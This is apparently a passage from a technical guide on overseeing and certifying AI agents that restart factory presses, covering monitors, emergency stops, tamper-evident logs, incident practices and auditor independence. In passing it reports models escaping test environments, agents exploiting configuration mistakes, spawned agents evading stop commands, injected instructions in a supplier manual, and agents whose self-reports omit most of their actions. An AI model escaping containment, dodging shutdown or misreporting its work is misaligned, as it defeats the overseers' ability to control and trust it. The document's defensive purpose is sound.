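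The response to an alarm should depend on how reliable the alarm is. If every alarm stopped the whole plant for half an hour, the plant would lose nearly three hours a day, mostly to false alarms. Pausing only the affected job loses much less time. The owner can reserve automatic stops of the entire system for breaches of a few precise rules, such as a press moving without the gate's approval.

### Which hazards monitoring can't cover

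A monitor prevents harm only if there is time to detect the fault, decide what to do and stop the system before somebody could get hurt. According to TechSpot, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. It must then pause the activity if it can't rule out a breach within 30 minutes. If one period follows the other, the activity could continue for an hour after it is detected.

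The times in this table are rough assumptions for the plant.

| What goes wrong | Time before possible harm | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| A press restarts with a technician inside | About a second | Nothing in time, so the gate has to prevent it |
| The planning agent tells a technician to open a fitting under pressure | A few minutes, while the technician walks to the press | Hold the message until a rule has checked the pressure; an alert sent afterwards may come too late |
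| A false note about hydraulic pressure enters shared memory | About seven minutes until the next job reads it | Reduce the number of jobs that use it |
| An agent orders the wrong roller | A day or more | Alert a person, who cancels the order |
| A new model makes more unsafe requests | Weeks, as long as the gate works | Show the trend, so that the owner can go back to the old model |

A fixed rule that detected the restart in a tenth of a second and cut the power automatically could work if the press stopped quickly enough. The rule would then be part of the safety function, even if the developer called it a monitor, and it would need the same SIL 2 development process and independent sensors as the gate.

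Even a fast monitor cannot detect a hazard if it reads only the trace and the trace looks normal. This is the case when a technician lies still under the ram after the panel's automatic sign-out. An assessor should therefore give monitoring no credit for the restart hazard. The assessor can give it some credit for slower hazards, but only if the owner has measured both its detection rate and how long people take to respond.

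### Finding the cause

An alarm often doesn't show where a failure began. Suppose the equipment agent requests a restart of press 4 while Ben is inside, and the gate blocks it. The monitor flags the equipment agent, but that agent was following the plan. The planning agent had relied on the shortened maintenance log, which left Ben out. A small model had shortened the log during an earlier job, so the original mistake isn't in this job's trace.

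The agent that takes the visible action tends to come last in a chain of messages, so it gets blamed for errors it received from others. More than one step may also reasonably be considered at fault. The planning agent could have read the full log instead of the short version, and correcting either step would have prevented the request.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well software can trace failures to their source. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with labels for the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the mistake that caused the task to fail. Across three automated methods, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent but only 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1 weren't good enough for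 practical use either.

If the plant's failures were like those in the benchmark, a method this accurate would name the right agent in about 11 of 20 investigations and the right step in about three. Today's models are much stronger than those of early 2025 and would probably do better. But some faults, such as the replies cut short in the AgentChaos tests, have remained hard to diagnose in later work. A stronger model also can't find a mistake that isn't in the trace, so the orchestrator has to record which earlier job each memory entry came from.

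If the software identifies the wrong agent almost half the time, switching off only the agent it identifies will often leave the source of the failure running. The owner should first pause everything that could contribute to the hazard, then look for the cause.

Engineers can test a suspected cause by correcting that step and rerunning the rest of the job with a simulated press. One successful rerun is weak evidence, because the agents might have succeeded without the correction. The engineers should therefore run both the corrected and uncorrected versions repeatedly, perhaps 20 times each. If the unsafe request appears in 14 of the uncorrected runs and one of the corrected runs, the step almost certainly contributed. If it appears in three uncorrected runs and one corrected run, the difference could easily be chance.

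### Stopping every agent

Switching off one program is simple, but a system of agents may have messages waiting in queues, calls in progress and helpers running on other computers. For the plant, a complete stop could go in this order:

1. The gate blocks all commands that could start or move a machine. This needs no cooperation from the agents, so it comes first.
2. The orchestrator stops assigning tasks, including retries and jobs scheduled for later.
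3. It cancels the tool calls in progress and lists those that may already have taken effect.
4. The software that issues credentials revokes them all.
5. The orchestrator stops every agent, including any that other agents started.
6. People check that the machines are in a safe state, and contact every technician who is acting on an agent's instruction.

Cancelling a call doesn't undo what it has already done. An order for a roller may have reached the supplier, or a press may have stopped with its ram raised. The press's own controller has to be able to secure the ram without a credential that the stop has just revoked. A furnace's cooling pump has to keep running, so the stop should transfer control of the pump to its back-up controller.

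Revoking a credential works only if the tools check for revocation. Many tools verify only the signature and the expiry time, so they would accept a stolen or forgotten credential until it expired. The plant's credentials last ten minutes, so activity could continue for up to ten minutes after revocation. The gate would still block unsafe restarts, but a parts order or a message to a technician could go through.

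The owner needs a list of credentials before anything goes wrong. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' team for customer incidents, recommends cataloguing every key, service account and delegation token beforehand, and determining what the team can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. A supervisor shouldn't have to work out during an incident whether stopping the records agent will also disable the sign-in panel.

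Agents that other agents have started are the easiest to miss. The plant forbids them, but a configuration mistake or a supplier's update could allow them. Systems that permit them should record each new agent's parent and job, so that a command to stop one agent can also stop every agent descended from it. Engineers can also make every agent's permission to act expire unless a central program renews it, say every 30 seconds. An agent that the stop command can't reach then loses its permission within 30 seconds, although a call it has already made may continue.

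Notes in shared memory can outlast the agents that wrote them. If a planning agent has saved "restart press 4 at 14:00", a new agent may carry out the plan once the system is running again. The stop should therefore also freeze shared memory and keep a copy for the investigation.

### What a stop within 35 seconds covers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a mechanism that halts a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this central system connects every research workload in which a model produces output, including agents in training and evaluation. If Control Room itself fails, the output stops too. This is a good design for an orchestrator to copy, since a fault in the stopping system then can't leave the agents running unsupervised.

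The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to intervene, so they don't include the time taken to notice the problem or make the decision. They end when the model's output stops, but stopping the output doesn't reverse commands the model has already sent. The figure covers OpenAI's research systems, not the products its customers use, so a plant that rents an OpenAI model can't claim the same figure.

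OpenAI can stop some training jobs without waiting for a human decision. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes training without an internet connection, in which a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. This rule is precise enough to justify an automatic stop, because a model in that setting has no legitimate reason to be online.

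Even if it worked perfectly, a 35-second stop would be far too slow for a press. At 30 strokes a minute, the press would complete about 17 strokes before the agents stopped, and it might keep running afterwards. The owner should run a drill with a simulated press and measure both the time until the agents' last tool call and the time until every machine is in a safe state. The drill should include a queued job, a call in progress and a helper agent on another computer.

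### Incidents and near-misses

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. They did so after a summer in which models from several companies had left their test environments and entered real organisations' systems. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, lists the practices by stage. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

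| Stage | Practices | In the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff and organisation | Limit each agent's network access, and practise the stop |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors | Feed known faulty traces to the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; shutting down undesired activity | Freeze the traces and shared memory, then find the cause |
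| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | Test the gate and the repaired fault before the next job |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying the government; informing the public | Tell the supplier about false orders |

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They say the practices may also apply to organisations that use such agents, which would include the plant. In its press release, NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt them.

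Much of the advice on preparation suits a factory. The agencies recommend restricting agents to intended communication channels, planning responses to particular scenarios in writing, and automating those responses. They tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. Johnson notes that the agencies also want senior executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. In the plant, a shift supervisor should be able to stop the agents without asking anybody, but more senior approval makes sense before they resume.

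The definitions fit the plant less well. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the operator's policies or controls. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical equipment without authorisation. But the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed it. If a line hidden in a supplier's manual led an agent to request a restart, the event would be an attack and not primarily a control incident. A misreading of "isolation requested" might not count as a control incident either, since no agent would have gone beyond its task.

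For safety, the owner should classify events by the harm they could have caused, whatever the agent's reasons. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that didn't become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The plant could count every unsafe restart request that the gate blocks as a near-miss, which would give the owner 14.6 cases a year to study, or one about every 25 days. The owner would learn almost nothing by waiting for accidents, because the plant's limit allows only one in 300 years, a period in which it would record about 4,400 near-misses.

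After a halt, the orchestrator should check which of the interrupted jobs' actions have already taken effect, then restart those jobs from fresh readings instead of letting the agents continue where they stopped. After a two-hour halt, about 17 new jobs are waiting, and the interrupted ones rely on information that is at least two hours old. Technicians may have entered or left several presses since then.

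The TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) also criticises the guidance, arguing that it leaves victims outside the organisation that runs the agents dangerously exposed. The agencies do recommend coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the practices are voluntary and are written for the operator of the agents. A company whose systems somebody else's agent has entered still depends on that operator to notice the problem, admit it and share the evidence.

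The same weakness could affect people around the plant. A contractor's technician might follow an agent's bad instruction and never learn that the owner recorded a near-miss. The owner should therefore agree in advance with contractors and suppliers on whom to call, how quickly, and which parts of the trace they may see.

Responsibilities are also unsettled when the model, the orchestrator and the factory belong to three different companies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as an area for future work, along with an update of NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. Until that work is done, the factory has to settle practical questions in its contracts, such as whether the model's supplier must keep its own records of a job and how soon it must hand them over.

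## Carrying out the audit and deciding on the certificate

The owner now has a list of hazards, a gate, test results and several months of execution traces. The assessor must check whether these match the running system, then decide whether to certify it. The plant's safety depends mainly on the gate, so the audit concentrates on whether a command can reach a press without passing through it, and whether people still behave as assumed in the safety calculation.

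### Comparing the documents with the running system

The assessor and the owner first agree in writing on the scope and the claim. In this case, the claim is that presses 1 to 6 will have at most one unsafe restart in 300 years. The assessor then reads the hazard analysis and checks each of its assumptions on site. For example, to check that technicians always sign in, the assessor compares the sign-in records with data from the presence sensors. According to The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*, assessors can download free templates for this kind of work.

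The assessor next compares the documented configuration with the real one. For example, the documents might list version 14 of the gate's rule file when the gate is running version 13, because an engineer replaced its computer in March and restored an old backup. Version 13 lacks the rule for presses that share a hydraulic supply, so the gate could allow a restart that injures a technician even though the documents show no fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, warn that a package can keep its name and version number while silently loading fewer rules. The assessor should therefore read the rule file, model versions, prompts and permissions from the running system.

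### What a trace must contain

When an assessor applies a rule such as "every restart needs a credential for that job" to a trace, there are three possible results, which *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls comply, violate and undecidable. A rule is undecidable if the trace omits a field the rule needs. If the plant's traces didn't record credentials, the assessor couldn't decide this rule for any of the year's 14,600 restart requests, whatever else the orchestrator had logged.

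| Field | Possible entry for job 1183 | What it lets the assessor check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Equipment agent, version 5 | Whether an approved agent acted |
| Model requested and model that answered | Requested "latest"; the November version answered | Whether the supplier has changed the model |
| Prompt version | 31 | Whether the agent had approved instructions |
| Parent task | Task 4, from the planning agent | Who asked for the action |
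| Memory entries read | Entries 8812 and 8840, with their versions | Which false entries could have influenced the request |
| Authority used | One restart of press 4, for the operator who opened the job | Whether the agent was entitled to make the request |
| Gate's decision | Allowed under rule file 14, with the sensor readings | Whether the gate applied the right rule |
| Tool result | Press running, according to its own sensors | Whether the action took effect |

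The entries on memory and authority are easy to leave out because engineers can usually find bugs without them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a chronological event log may not show whether memory influenced a tool call. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly notes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not whose request authorised the recipient.

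OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common names for many of these fields, so that different monitoring tools can read the same trace. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which helps reveal when a supplier has updated a model. Recording the agent's instructions and messages is optional, so a trace can follow the conventions without showing which prompt the agent had. The plant's owner should add the prompt version to every record.

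The orchestrator has to record each event when it happens, rather than leaving the agents to report it afterwards. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' own reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary is naturally shorter than a log, but an assessor can't rely on it to include the actions that matter.

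If agents from several companies work on the same job, someone also has to combine their records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this duty to whoever operates the orchestration layer.

### Protecting the log and the people in it

Most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a short code, called a hash, calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

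Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested whether a hash chain reveals tampering by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry depends on it. Adding a combined hash for every batch of 100 events revealed these changes as well. Neither method could detect a complete second version of the log, because each version was internally consistent. Detecting that required a hash the owner had already published elsewhere.

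The researchers published theirs on a blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. The plant doesn't need a blockchain, since its orchestrator can send a hash to the assessor every hour. The owner could still falsify the current hour's entries, but not earlier ones. Nian and colleagues describe software that checks each tool call and signs the record, with a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

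A complete trace also creates a privacy problem. The plant's traces show when each technician entered a press, how long the repair took and what the technician wrote. A manager could use them to rank staff. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also notes that complete logs are valuable targets for attackers. The owner should limit who can read the traces, for what purpose and for how long. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can be given only the keys to those three. This doesn't protect the events if somebody obtains the key to a whole batch, and the owner still has to keep the traces until the next audit.

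### Finding what the log left out

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed the recorded entries, but an event that the software never recorded leaves no gap in the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that their system doesn't guarantee a complete log. The assessor therefore has to compare the orchestrator's log with records that the orchestrator doesn't write.

Restarts are the easiest case because each press's controller can count its own starts. Suppose the orchestrator's log for 30 days lists 1,199 restarts that the gate allowed, while the controllers counted 1,212 starts. Operators started presses by hand 11 times, which leaves two starts unexplained. The log may have lost two records, or two commands may have bypassed the gate. A bypass would invalidate the whole safety argument, so the assessor can't ignore even this small a difference.

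The auditor should also check that every restart in the orchestrator's log appears in the controller's log. A missing entry suggests that the restart tool reported success for a restart that never happened.

If no reliable counter exists, the assessor can use the overlap between incomplete records to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose 270 instructions to technicians appear in both the orchestrator's log and the messaging service's records, 30 appear only in the log, and 9 appear only in the service's records. The estimated number missing from both is 30 × 9 ÷ 270, or one.

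The calculation assumes that the two records miss actions independently. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of it by repeatedly shutting down the software that collected two sets of activity logs. When the estimate also used a record of the system's final state, its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. When it used only the two activity logs, which had lost records in the same outages, the interval contained the true number in 10 runs.

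Theodoro had set aside 23 of the planned 300 runs, mostly because of timing problems on the laptop. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. In separate simulations where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't reveal, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. Nothing in the output showed that the estimate had become unreliable. The method suits routine messages, but the owner should install a counter for anything that moves a machine.

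### How many traces to read

The plant produces 73,000 traces a year, far too many for a person to read. If a violation occurs in a proportion p of them, the chance that n randomly chosen traces include at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of traces contain a violation, an auditor has to read 299 randomly chosen traces to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. At 20 minutes per trace, that takes about 100 hours. The figure of 299 assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. An auditor who notices only four out of five needs to read 373 traces for the same chance.

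The assessor must choose the traces, and must do so only after the owner has handed over the log's hashes. Otherwise, the owner could remove awkward traces first. The choice should also be random. The last 299 traces would cover only a day and a half, and if that period fell on a weekend, the sample might not include the crew that normally works nights.

A clean sample doesn't rule out rarer violations. If a violation occurs in 1 of every 1,000 traces, a sample of 299 has a 26% chance of including one. If a dangerous event happens just once in the year, the sample has a 0.4% chance of including it.

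The assessor should therefore examine every rare action that could seriously injure someone. Software can check all 14,600 restart requests for a valid credential, a gate decision and a matching start. A person can then read the 15 or so requests that the gate blocked, along with every unexplained start and every time somebody overrode a rule. The assessor should also examine every instruction to work on pressurised parts, because the gate doesn't check them. The random sample is still useful for finding problems that nobody thought to search for.

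### Tests, interviews and findings

The assessor repeats the tests for the failures that would do the most harm, plus a few others chosen at random, without announcing which ones. For the plant, the repeated tests should include tripping every presence sensor by hand, sending the gate an outdated reading, and timing how long the agents take to stop completely.

Interviews reveal habits that traces don't record. An operator asked whether the night shift follows the procedure will probably say yes, so it works better to ask what happened the last time the gate blocked a job, or to have the operator demonstrate a restart. The assessor can then compare the answers with the records. If the presence sensors detected people in a press 12 times last month when nobody had signed in, the assumption that people always sign in is false.

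Findings need grades that determine what happens next. One possible scheme is:

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Somebody could be injured, and no working barrier prevents it | A service tool can move press 4 without the gate | The owner disconnects the tool immediately |
| Major | A safety claim lacks the evidence it needs | Two press starts have no explanation | No certificate until the owner resolves it |
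| Minor | The fault doesn't affect any safety claim | Some orders for spare parts lack a prompt version | The owner corrects it by an agreed date |

An undecidable safety rule should count as a major finding. Otherwise an owner could get better results by recording less.

### A short safety case

The owner then assembles the evidence into a safety case. According to a note in IEC's 2025 draft, the owner can use it to demonstrate conformity, provided its arguments are "clear, comprehensive and defensible" and apply to the environment where the system will operate.

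The plant's main claim is that restart requests from the agents cause at most one unsafe restart in 300 years, because every such request has to pass a gate that doesn't depend on the agents. This argument needs five supporting claims, each of which would fail if a particular doubt about it were true.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every command that moves a press passes through the gate | Connections traced back from the motor; matching counts of starts | A forgotten service tool has its own connection |
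| The gate's rule is right | The hazard analysis; tests of all 1,024 combinations of conditions | A technician lies still after an automatic sign-out |
| The gate gets its facts independently of the agents | Wiring checks; each sensor tripped by hand | The gate and the agents use the same list of sensors |
| The hardware rarely fails dangerously | Estimated rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, against a limit of 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | Dust makes the sensors fail more often than the manufacturer's data suggest |
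| The first four claims stay true | Change records; the daily relay test | Engineers change the gate without telling the assessor |

Listing the doubts makes the case easier to judge, because the assessor can ask what the owner did about each one. More tests of the 1,024 combinations wouldn't resolve the doubt about the motionless technician, since they all assume the sensor's reading is correct. To resolve it, the owner has to fit a sensor that detects people lying still and test it with someone lying under a locked ram.

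The case doesn't cover the agents' advice to technicians, which needs a separate case or has to stay outside the certificate.

### A safety case that fails

Suppose another version of the plant has a small database that collects the sensor readings for all six presses. The agents read it before requesting a restart, and the gate reads it before allowing one. The owner multiplies the rate of unsafe requests (1 in 1,000) by the share of them that the gate wrongly allows (2.3 in 10,000) and concludes that the plant just meets its limit.

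The conclusion could be wrong even if the tests measured both rates correctly. For example, the database might stop updating for one hour a month but continue to supply its last reading. About 20 restart requests a year would fall within those hours. If a technician had entered the press since the last update in 1 of every 200 of those requests, the agents and the gate would both rely on a reading that shows the press as empty. The plant would then have an unsafe restart about once every ten years, which is 30 times the permitted rate.

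The owner's multiplication is valid only if the agents and the gate make mistakes independently, and here one frozen database misleads both. Testing the gate more thoroughly wouldn't reveal the problem if the testers supplied fresh readings. An extra checking program wouldn't help either. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a checker reading the same records through the same connection inherits that connection's faults, even if it contains no AI.

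The assessor should refuse this case. The owner can repair it by wiring the sensors directly to the gate and having the gate reject any reading more than a second old. The agents can keep using the database, because an error there would then lead only to a blocked request.

### Certify, certify with conditions, or refuse

The assessor can certify the restart function if the evidence supports every claim and no remaining doubt could defeat one.

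Certification with conditions makes sense if a restriction would remove the problem and somebody can check that the owner is following it. If presses 5 and 6 still have sensors that don't detect motionless people, the certificate can cover presses 1 to 4 and require the owner to disconnect the restart tool from the other two. "Technicians must take extra care" isn't an acceptable condition, because nobody can check it and it relies on good intentions instead of a safeguard. A promise to fit better sensors next year isn't acceptable either if the agents keep restarting all six presses in the meantime.

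The assessor should refuse the certificate if a safety claim is false or nobody has shown it to be true. A refusal for lack of evidence doesn't mean the system is dangerous, and the owner can apply again with better records. Ghanem and Al-Bander allow AI systems to gather evidence for an audit, but they require the opinion to come from a named person with the authority to withhold approval.

A certificate for the plant might read as follows.

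| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| What it covers | Restarts that agents request on presses 1 to 4 after a jam, using gate software 2.1 and rule file 14 |
| Claim | The restart function meets SIL 2, with at most one unsafe restart in 300 years across the four presses |
| What it excludes | Restarts after a change of tooling, advice to technicians, the quality of repairs, and presses 5 and 6 |
| Assumptions | Technicians sign in with their own badges, and nobody bypasses a guard |
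| Continuing duties | Test the relay daily, compare the counts of starts monthly, and keep traces until the next audit |
| Automatic suspension | A press moves without the gate's approval, or a start remains unexplained for 24 hours |
| Duration | One year, with an unannounced visit after about six months |

To renew the certificate, the assessor draws a new random sample and looks at what has changed since the last audit. A rise in blocked restarts from 15 a year to 60 wouldn't breach its terms, but the assessor should ask why the agents have become worse.

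### What each change reopens

An annual visit is too infrequent for software that may change every week. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that a certificate list the conditions it depends on and lapse, or drop to a lower status, when one of them changes materially. They wrote mainly about companies that develop the most advanced models, but the idea suits the plant well. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. For the plant, it is simpler to base that decision on which part changes.

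| Change | What the owner repeats | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | Tests of whole jobs, injected faults and attacks | The old version stays in use |
| Model update by the supplier | The same tests, as soon as the owner learns of it | People approve all instructions about pressure or power |
| New agent | The hazard analysis for its messages and permissions, then the same tests | It works only with a simulated press |
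| New tool | A direct test of what it can reach, then the hazard analysis | It stays disconnected |
| New memory store | The false-entry test, including deletion and backups | The old store stays in use |
| New routing rule | Tests of every route it can choose, then whole jobs | The old rule stays in use |
| Gate software, rule file or sensors | The assessment of the restart function | Agents can't restart the affected presses |

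Only the change in the last row always reopens the restart certificate, but adding a tool also reopens it if the tool can move a machine. A new model or prompt doesn't require another SIL 2 assessment as long as the gate doesn't depend on the agents.

Supplier updates are the hardest to control because the owner may not know about them. The contract should fix an exact model version and require notice before the supplier withdraws it. The model name in the trace may not reflect every change. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have changed how several instances of a model work together, or made a model cheaper to run, before outsiders could reassess the risks.

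The owner can therefore run the same 50 test jobs every night and compare the results, which would quickly reveal a large change in behaviour. But if an update caused a dangerous error in 1% of jobs, one night's tests would have only a 39% chance of including such an error. An owner who can't get advance notice of updates should keep the agents' advice on hazardous work outside the certificate.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

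All these judgements depend on an assessor who is willing to refuse a certificate. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 already requires more independence at higher SILs, ranging from an independent person to an independent organisation. The draft third edition has a binding annex that sets separate minimum levels of independence for verification, validation, and audit and assessment. IEC's 2026 listing also mentions more detailed competence requirements, which matter because few functional safety assessors have much experience with language models.

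Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose the plant's owner hires an outside firm, which would earn a 2 for control. If the firm reads the traces with an AI assistant that uses the same model and connections as the plant's agents, the whole audit gets a 0, because the assistant could misread "clear 4" just as the agents did. A person who repeats the important checks by hand avoids that problem.

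The scale is a useful checklist, but its numbers are judgements. Nobody has shown that a 2 for control provides as much protection as a 2 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander's estimates of the percentage of faults each kind of audit finds come from a model with assumed inputs, so an owner shouldn't quote them as measurements.

The most common objection to private certification is that the client chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor that refuses certificates may lose customers to one that doesn't. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, warns company boards about firms that sell cheap, easy security audits. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's accusation that Delve, a compliance start-up, fabricated evidence and sent clients to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve denies this and says independent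 auditors are responsible for the final opinions. A buyer could not have told from the certificates alone whether the accusation was true.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that certifiers depend on their reputation and accreditation. That safeguard works best where mistakes come to light quickly. At a rate of one unsafe restart in 300 years, a careless assessor could certify plants for an entire career without an accident.

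Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor's fee should not depend on the result and that no client should provide too much of an auditor's income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%, though this may be hard to meet in a field with few clients. They also recommend public disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before auditors move to companies they have audited, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.

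These measures reduce the conflict of interest, but the client still pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also consider having auditors paid by insurers, from funds run by regulators, or through an industry levy. They think the insurer and regulator models deserve particular attention but do not recommend any single one, because there is little evidence yet on how well any of them works. Some of the paper's contributors work for auditing organisations or for AIUC, which would benefit from more auditing.

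Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate assessments, since they pay for accidents. But an insurer with 100 plants like this one would see only one unsafe restart every three years if all met the limit. It would therefore take many years to tell good assessors from bad ones by their accident records. The insurer would learn faster by paying a second assessor to repeat part of some randomly chosen audits.

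The plant's owner can't change how the industry pays for audits, but can ask the insurer to choose the assessor, can pay the full fee in advance, and can agree that the insurer will receive the report whatever its conclusion. The owner should also ask how many certificates the assessor has refused. If the assessor has never refused one, the owner should ask for evidence that all the clients deserved theirs.
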